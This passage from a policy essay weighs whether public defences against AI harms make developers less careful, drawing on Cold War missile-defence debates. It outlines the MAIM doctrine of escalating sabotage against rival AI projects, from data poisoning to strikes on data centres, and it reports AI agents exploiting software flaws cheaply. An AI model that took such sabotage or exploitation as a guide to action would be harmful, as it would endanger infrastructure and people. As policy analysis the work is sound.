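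A better approach would be to find a measure that protects against one danger but not another. Suppose a new law forces every company that makes DNA to order to screen its customers, while computer security stays the same. Suppose also that a developer spent 60 days testing its safeguards against biological misuse and 60 days testing those against hacking before the law, but spends 40 and 50 days afterwards. The ten-day fall in both probably has a common cause, such as a closer race between developers. The further ten-day fall in biology testing would be evidence that the law made the developer less careful. One developer and one law wouldn't be enough, because the biology team might have found a faster test that month. If the same pattern appeared across several developers and several laws introduced at different times, coincidence would be less likely.

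Companies' internal documents could show why a developer held back less. For each model that reaches a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a report for its safety advisers on the safeguards and the remaining risk. An outside auditor could read a series of these reports and record whether the advisers cited better public defences when they approved weaker safeguards or shorter tests. The auditor could also check whether a developer had set a condition for release in advance and, if so, whether it had kept to it. Without that information, outsiders might not be able to tell a planned release from a drop in care.

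Researchers could also run an experiment with the safety reviewers who make these decisions. They could give reviewers at several companies the same description of a model, telling half of them that hospitals and power companies were well protected and the other half that they were not. If the first group approved the model more often, the researchers could then ask both groups how much harm they expected. Reviewers might be right to approve a model if the defences would reduce the damage it could do, but they would be wrong to approve it because of defences that wouldn't work against it. For example, hospital generators would be little reason to approve a model that could help to start a pandemic.

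## Which Cold War lessons about defences still apply to AI?

Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to better public defences, so a government planning such defences has to rely partly on older experience. Cold War analysts learned to ask what a defence would protect, whether an opponent could overcome it for less than the defence cost, and what limits should go with it. These questions are also useful for AI, though the answers sometimes differ.

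### Protecting hospitals or protecting data centres

The Office of Technology Assessment thought interceptors were relatively stabilising when they guarded missile silos, but not when they guarded only cities. With AI, the contentious step is protecting the data centres where a country trains its most advanced models, because a rival may want to be able to disable them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other country. If it lost control of the system, other countries would also be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM),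 after mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage would begin quietly and escalate if that failed:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers damage it covertly, for instance by tampering with its training data.
3. Hackers attack openly, perhaps shutting down a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. The military attacks the data centre itself.
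5. The government threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM works only if the data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening them would be unwise, and compare leaving them exposed with the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence.

Hardening could embolden the country that did it. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance but lose 20 by making any attempt, successful or not. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, the expected gain is 10, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so the attempt isn't worth making. If the government moves its data centres underground and secures its networks, and the rivals' chance falls to 50%, the expected gain rises to 50 and the attempt looks attractive.

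The construction work could also provoke rivals, who would see that they were losing their chance to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that if a country hardened its project and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

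Putting generators in hospitals doesn't change the 90% figure. A rival could still disable the data centre, so the government has no new reason to seek dominance. Unlike a missile shield, this kind of hardening leaves the other side's deterrent intact.

The separation isn't perfect, though. A more secure power grid also keeps data centres running, and AI companies use much of the same software as hospitals. A country that could cope with attacks on its cities' water and electricity would have less to fear from the last stage of the sabotage. To reassure its rivals, a government could start with measures that do little for data centres, such as hand-operated water pumps.

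Leaving data centres exposed is risky too, because weak security also helps criminals who want to steal a dangerous model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States deter attacks on its AI assets, but warns that publicly naming them as strategic targets could draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

### Is the threat of sabotage believable?

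Critics doubt that governments could carry out MAIM's threats or keep them under control. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two governments also wouldn't know when to attack, because progress will probably come in many small, uneven steps with no obvious threshold. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

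Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, stresses how difficult it is to see what a rival's AI project has achieved. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that once AI systems can improve themselves without human help, the final stage of development might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one country could get far enough ahead for sabotage to be necessary, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart.

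Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the final stage lasting months to years. They think data centres are easy to attack, because the largest produce so much heat that they are hard to build underground, and most AI companies have lax security. They also deny that a deterrent needs an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

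Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A government that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Frightened governments might attack each other's data centres even without a doctrine, and agreed warnings and inspections would at least make this less chaotic.

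Even if that reply is right about the danger, it doesn't show that the doctrine would reduce it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI companies may soon have large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing their security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would remain, and the arrangement would become "dangerously unstable". A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there. They don't reject deterrence altogether, because it could buy time for safety research. An unrestrained race might also be just as likely to end in nuclear war, and they can't say which is more dangerous.

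Mazarr proposes hardening data centres as part of a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, protect the rest of society, and promise not to attack China's AI projects. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI industry.

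Both camps cite the nuclear precedent, but they disagree about what a data centre resembles. Mazarr compares it to a missile silo, which makes everyone safer when an enemy can't destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it more like a factory building a weapon that would make its owner invulnerable. Either comparison could fit, depending on how close the data centre's models are to giving one country a decisive advantage, and outsiders may be unable to tell how close they are.

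The case for hardening hospitals doesn't depend on whether the threat of sabotage is believable. If it is, hardening data centres removes a source of restraint, but hardening hospitals mostly doesn't. If nobody believes the threat, there is little restraint of this kind to remove, so neither measure would embolden a government by weakening it.

### How AI could revive the nuclear argument

AI could also revive the original dispute about missile defence, with the same kinds of governments on each side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports concerns that advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Either would weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate.

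Missile defences would be especially dangerous in combination with AI that helps find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. In Kent's example of conditional survival, Soviet interceptors could stop all 3,800 American warheads that survived a first strike, 3,000 of them at sea. If AI had helped the Soviet Union find and destroy half of those at sea, only 2,300 warheads would have been left, and a much smaller defence could have stopped them. A country could therefore come closer to a disarming first strike without building more interceptors.

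Rendall and colleagues, however, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a submarine's owner can try to make it quieter or add decoys. Fearon's essay appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

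But countermeasures may take too long. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use submarines of this class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up science and engineering, a rival might find a way to track the submarine before its builders could change the design.

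Governments might also act on the fear alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers it deeply uncertain whether powerful AI could give one country a decisive advantage, but expects the possibility to worry security officials more as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, which is provocation in the original, nuclear sense.

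The critics' argument applies here almost unchanged, because both sides have cities to lose and both plan around what the other might do. It applies to missile shields and submarine tracking, but it is no reason to oppose air filters or secure hospital software, which don't affect whether a submarine can retaliate.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Hardening that makes a country better able to cope with AI accidents could encourage it to race, even if every deterrent stays intact. Jackson's July 2026 paper for RAND makes this possibility explicit by recommending resilience as a way to compete.

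Jackson distinguishes a sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of using it afterwards. The winner of the sprint starts to benefit first, but also starts to suffer accidents, crime and social disruption. The net benefit is what counts in the long run. According to Jackson, American and Chinese strategy documents discuss managing AI risk but don't treat skill at managing it as a national advantage.

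In one of Jackson's illustrations, the runner-up's accident costs are 5% lower than the winner's, and this is enough for it to overtake. Some invented numbers show when such a small difference would matter. Suppose that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner starts five years early:

| Winner's yearly accident costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up overtakes |
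|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 900 years after it starts |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 11 years after it starts |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | At once, since the winner is already losing money |

Resilience decides the contest only if accidents use up most of the benefit. If they are cheap, getting there first is worth far more. (The last row assumes that the winner's accidents don't hurt the runner-up before it has AI of its own. Jackson notes that they might.)

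A government that believes it can do well from second place has less reason to cut corners to come first, which partly answers the fear that protected countries will race harder. Resilience can also spread without alarming anyone. If one country prepares its hospitals for AI accidents, its rival can do the same and both are safer, whereas two good missile shields could still leave each side tempted to strike first.

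But Jackson also says that resilience measures would "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" by acting as a hedge against its risks. They would also help a country adopt AI throughout its economy. In the middle row of the table, cutting accident costs by 5% raises the net benefit by 45%, from 10 to 14.5. That is a strong reason to use more AI, and if benefits and costs both grow with use, using only about 5% more would bring the country's total accident costs back to their original level. Its neighbours could be worse off from the start, because accidents spread across borders in Jackson's worse scenarios.

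Jackson thinks that treating resilience as part of a country's competitive advantage would counter a race to the bottom on safety. It could do so if governments came to see that accidents would make them lose the competition. But resilience measures also make accidents less damaging, which weakens the incentive to prevent them, and Jackson doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

Jackson's argument also leaves out the cases that worry people most. Jackson deliberately excludes human extinction and other extreme outcomes, which would leave no country to enjoy an advantage, as well as the possibility that other countries would try to deny a winner the benefits, as MAIM predicts. The paper therefore gives reason to fear faster adoption and less reason to fear a desperate sprint, but only if accidents are survivable and rivals don't sabotage each other.

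### What it costs to overcome a defence

McNamara's objection that the Soviet Union would overwhelm a missile defence rested partly on a study that Kent led at the Pentagon in 1964. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) describes how the team worked out what it would cost to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. They considered fallout shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, attacks on Soviet missile bases, and hunting submarines. They divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each would save the same number of lives.

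Keeping 70% of the American population alive would cost $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defence and $5.2 billion for civil defence. The team also asked how much more the United States would have to spend to stay at 70% if the Soviet Union built more missiles in response.

| Share of Americans surviving | US spending to offset each extra Soviet dollar, at the official exchange rate | The same, with Soviet missiles priced like American ones |
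|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.80 | About $2 |
| 90% | $1.70 | Probably $6 |

According to the revised figures, the Soviet Union could always undo the protection for less than the United States had spent on it, and better protection was harder to maintain. McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. Even success would be hard to defend politically, since 70% survival meant more than 60 million dead. He proposed seeking a treaty to limit nationwide defences instead.

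However, the result depended on how the team valued Soviet missiles. At the official exchange rate, defence cost less than attack at 70% survival. Comparing the costs of attack and defence in AI is similarly difficult, because the answer can depend on a guess about what attackers pay.

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, turned this reasoning into a test for the new missile defence programme. A defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, or it would tempt the enemy to destroy it first. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, which meant adding defence had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union would have a reason to keep building missiles.

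Nitze's cost test matters only when an opponent can respond to a defence, as hackers do to better software security. A hospital protecting against accidents faces no such opponent, so it can compare the price of the protection with the harm prevented.

Software defence also differs from missile defence in how its costs scale. An interceptor can stop only one warhead, but a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every user. An attacker can likewise use one unrepaired flaw against thousands of victims. The cost per target can therefore become very small for both sides, and the outcome depends heavily on whether defenders find the flaw and install the repair before attackers use it.

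AI had already made some attacks cheap by 2024. Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known security flaws. When given a description of each flaw, the model exploited 87% of them, at an average of $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7%. At that stage, AI was much better at attacking people who were slow to install security updates than at finding new flaws.

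AI soon learned to find new software flaws. Anthropic (2025) reported in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* that GPT-5 had searched 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, at a cost of $3,476. The model found two previously unknown flaws and, in a simulation, used them to steal $3,694. An attacker would have paid $1,738 per flaw, while the owner of one contract could have checked it for $1.22. All the owners together would have paid as much as the attacker, and each would have had to check before release, because a smart contract often can't be changed once it is running.

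Mathematical proof could give defenders a more lasting advantage. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its model Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

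A defence backed by a proof can pass Nitze's test against a particular kind of attack, however much the attacker spends. If a library provably can't crash with a certain kind of memory error, an attacker gains nothing by spending another million dollars looking for one. Kent's team never found such a defence, because the Soviet Union could always add another missile.

But each proof covers only specific properties under specific conditions. One, for example, shows that test programs built from a library for a particular family of chips can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. Attackers can look for flaws outside those conditions or go around the software. Suppose breaking into a company costs $1,000 through a memory error and $1,500 by tricking an employee. Proving that there are no memory errors raises the cost of a break-in by at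 most $500, because the attacker can trick an employee instead.

Repairs can also cause damage. Jackson recalls that in 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $13 billion worldwide. Some companies may not bother with protection if they expect an attack to reach them anyway through a careless supplier. A government or a large AI company could help by paying to verify widely used software, since everyone who uses it would benefit.

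Software security therefore does better on Nitze's test than missile defence did, at least for flaws that defenders can fix everywhere at once. It does worse where every organisation must fix its own systems, as many hospitals and small water companies must. There is too little evidence to estimate an overall ratio like Kent's, and a ratio measured this year might not hold for next year's models.

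### Adding limits to protection

McNamara suggested a treaty on defences partly to make limits on offensive weapons possible. The superpowers limited both in 1972, when they signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

The useful part of this precedent for AI is that the two governments dealt with protection and the dangerous activity together, without having to ban protection. Kent describes a case from 1991, when American officials were considering letting both countries build a small defence against attacks by third countries. Kent worked out how much such a defence would weaken an American attack with 1,000 warheads. With 200 interceptors that each worked 70% of the time, the Soviet Union could save about 14% of what the warheads would otherwise destroy. If it also had northern radars that showed where each warhead was going,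 it could defend its most valuable targets first and save 32%.

Kent advised allowing a few hundred interceptors, forbidding those radars and developing better decoys. The Soviet Union could then have had some protection against its neighbours without weakening the American deterrent much. The plan became irrelevant when the Soviet Union collapsed, but it shows that a limit can target whatever makes a defence dangerous.

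The danger with AI hardening is that developers will respond by building or releasing riskier systems, so the limit should apply to what developers build and release. The legal ceiling on capability that Trammell suggests would do this, and a regulator could raise it gradually as protection improved. If hardening halved the damage from each accident, for example, the regulator could let companies run 50% more AI systems of the same kind and total harm would still fall by a quarter.

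Conditions on release could work in a similar way. A regulator might allow the general sale of a hacking model only after a certain share of hospitals had installed patches for the flaws the model could find. Developers would then have a reason to help with the patching, but also to exaggerate how well the patches worked, so someone else would need to measure that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose that countries agree on limits, such as compulsory safety tests or a ban on building AGI while the risks are too high. Governments could also cooperate on preparing society for advanced AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a narrower promise, in which a country would guarantee that its AI projects wouldn't undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The guarantee would rely on technology in the computing hardware, which might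 make it more believable than a diplomatic promise.

The RAND strategies for resilience contain little of this. Mazarr combines hardening with a promise not to attack rival AI projects, but also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall behind. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy doesn't restrict the pace of progress. Jackson welcomes resilience partly because it doesn't force a choice between safety and speed. These strategies might well make war less likely, but they leave developers free to offset the added safety by taking more risks.

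Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on missile defences, partly because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres instead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on chips would let systems become more dangerous every year. Inspections might also reveal commercial or military secrets.

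A limit can also end before the protection does. The ABM Treaty let either party leave with six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001. If countries abandoned a ceiling on AI capability, their hospitals would still have generators, but companies could suddenly release systems it had held back. A government could guard against this by writing the same ceiling into its companies' licences, so that leaving the treaty wouldn't automatically remove it.
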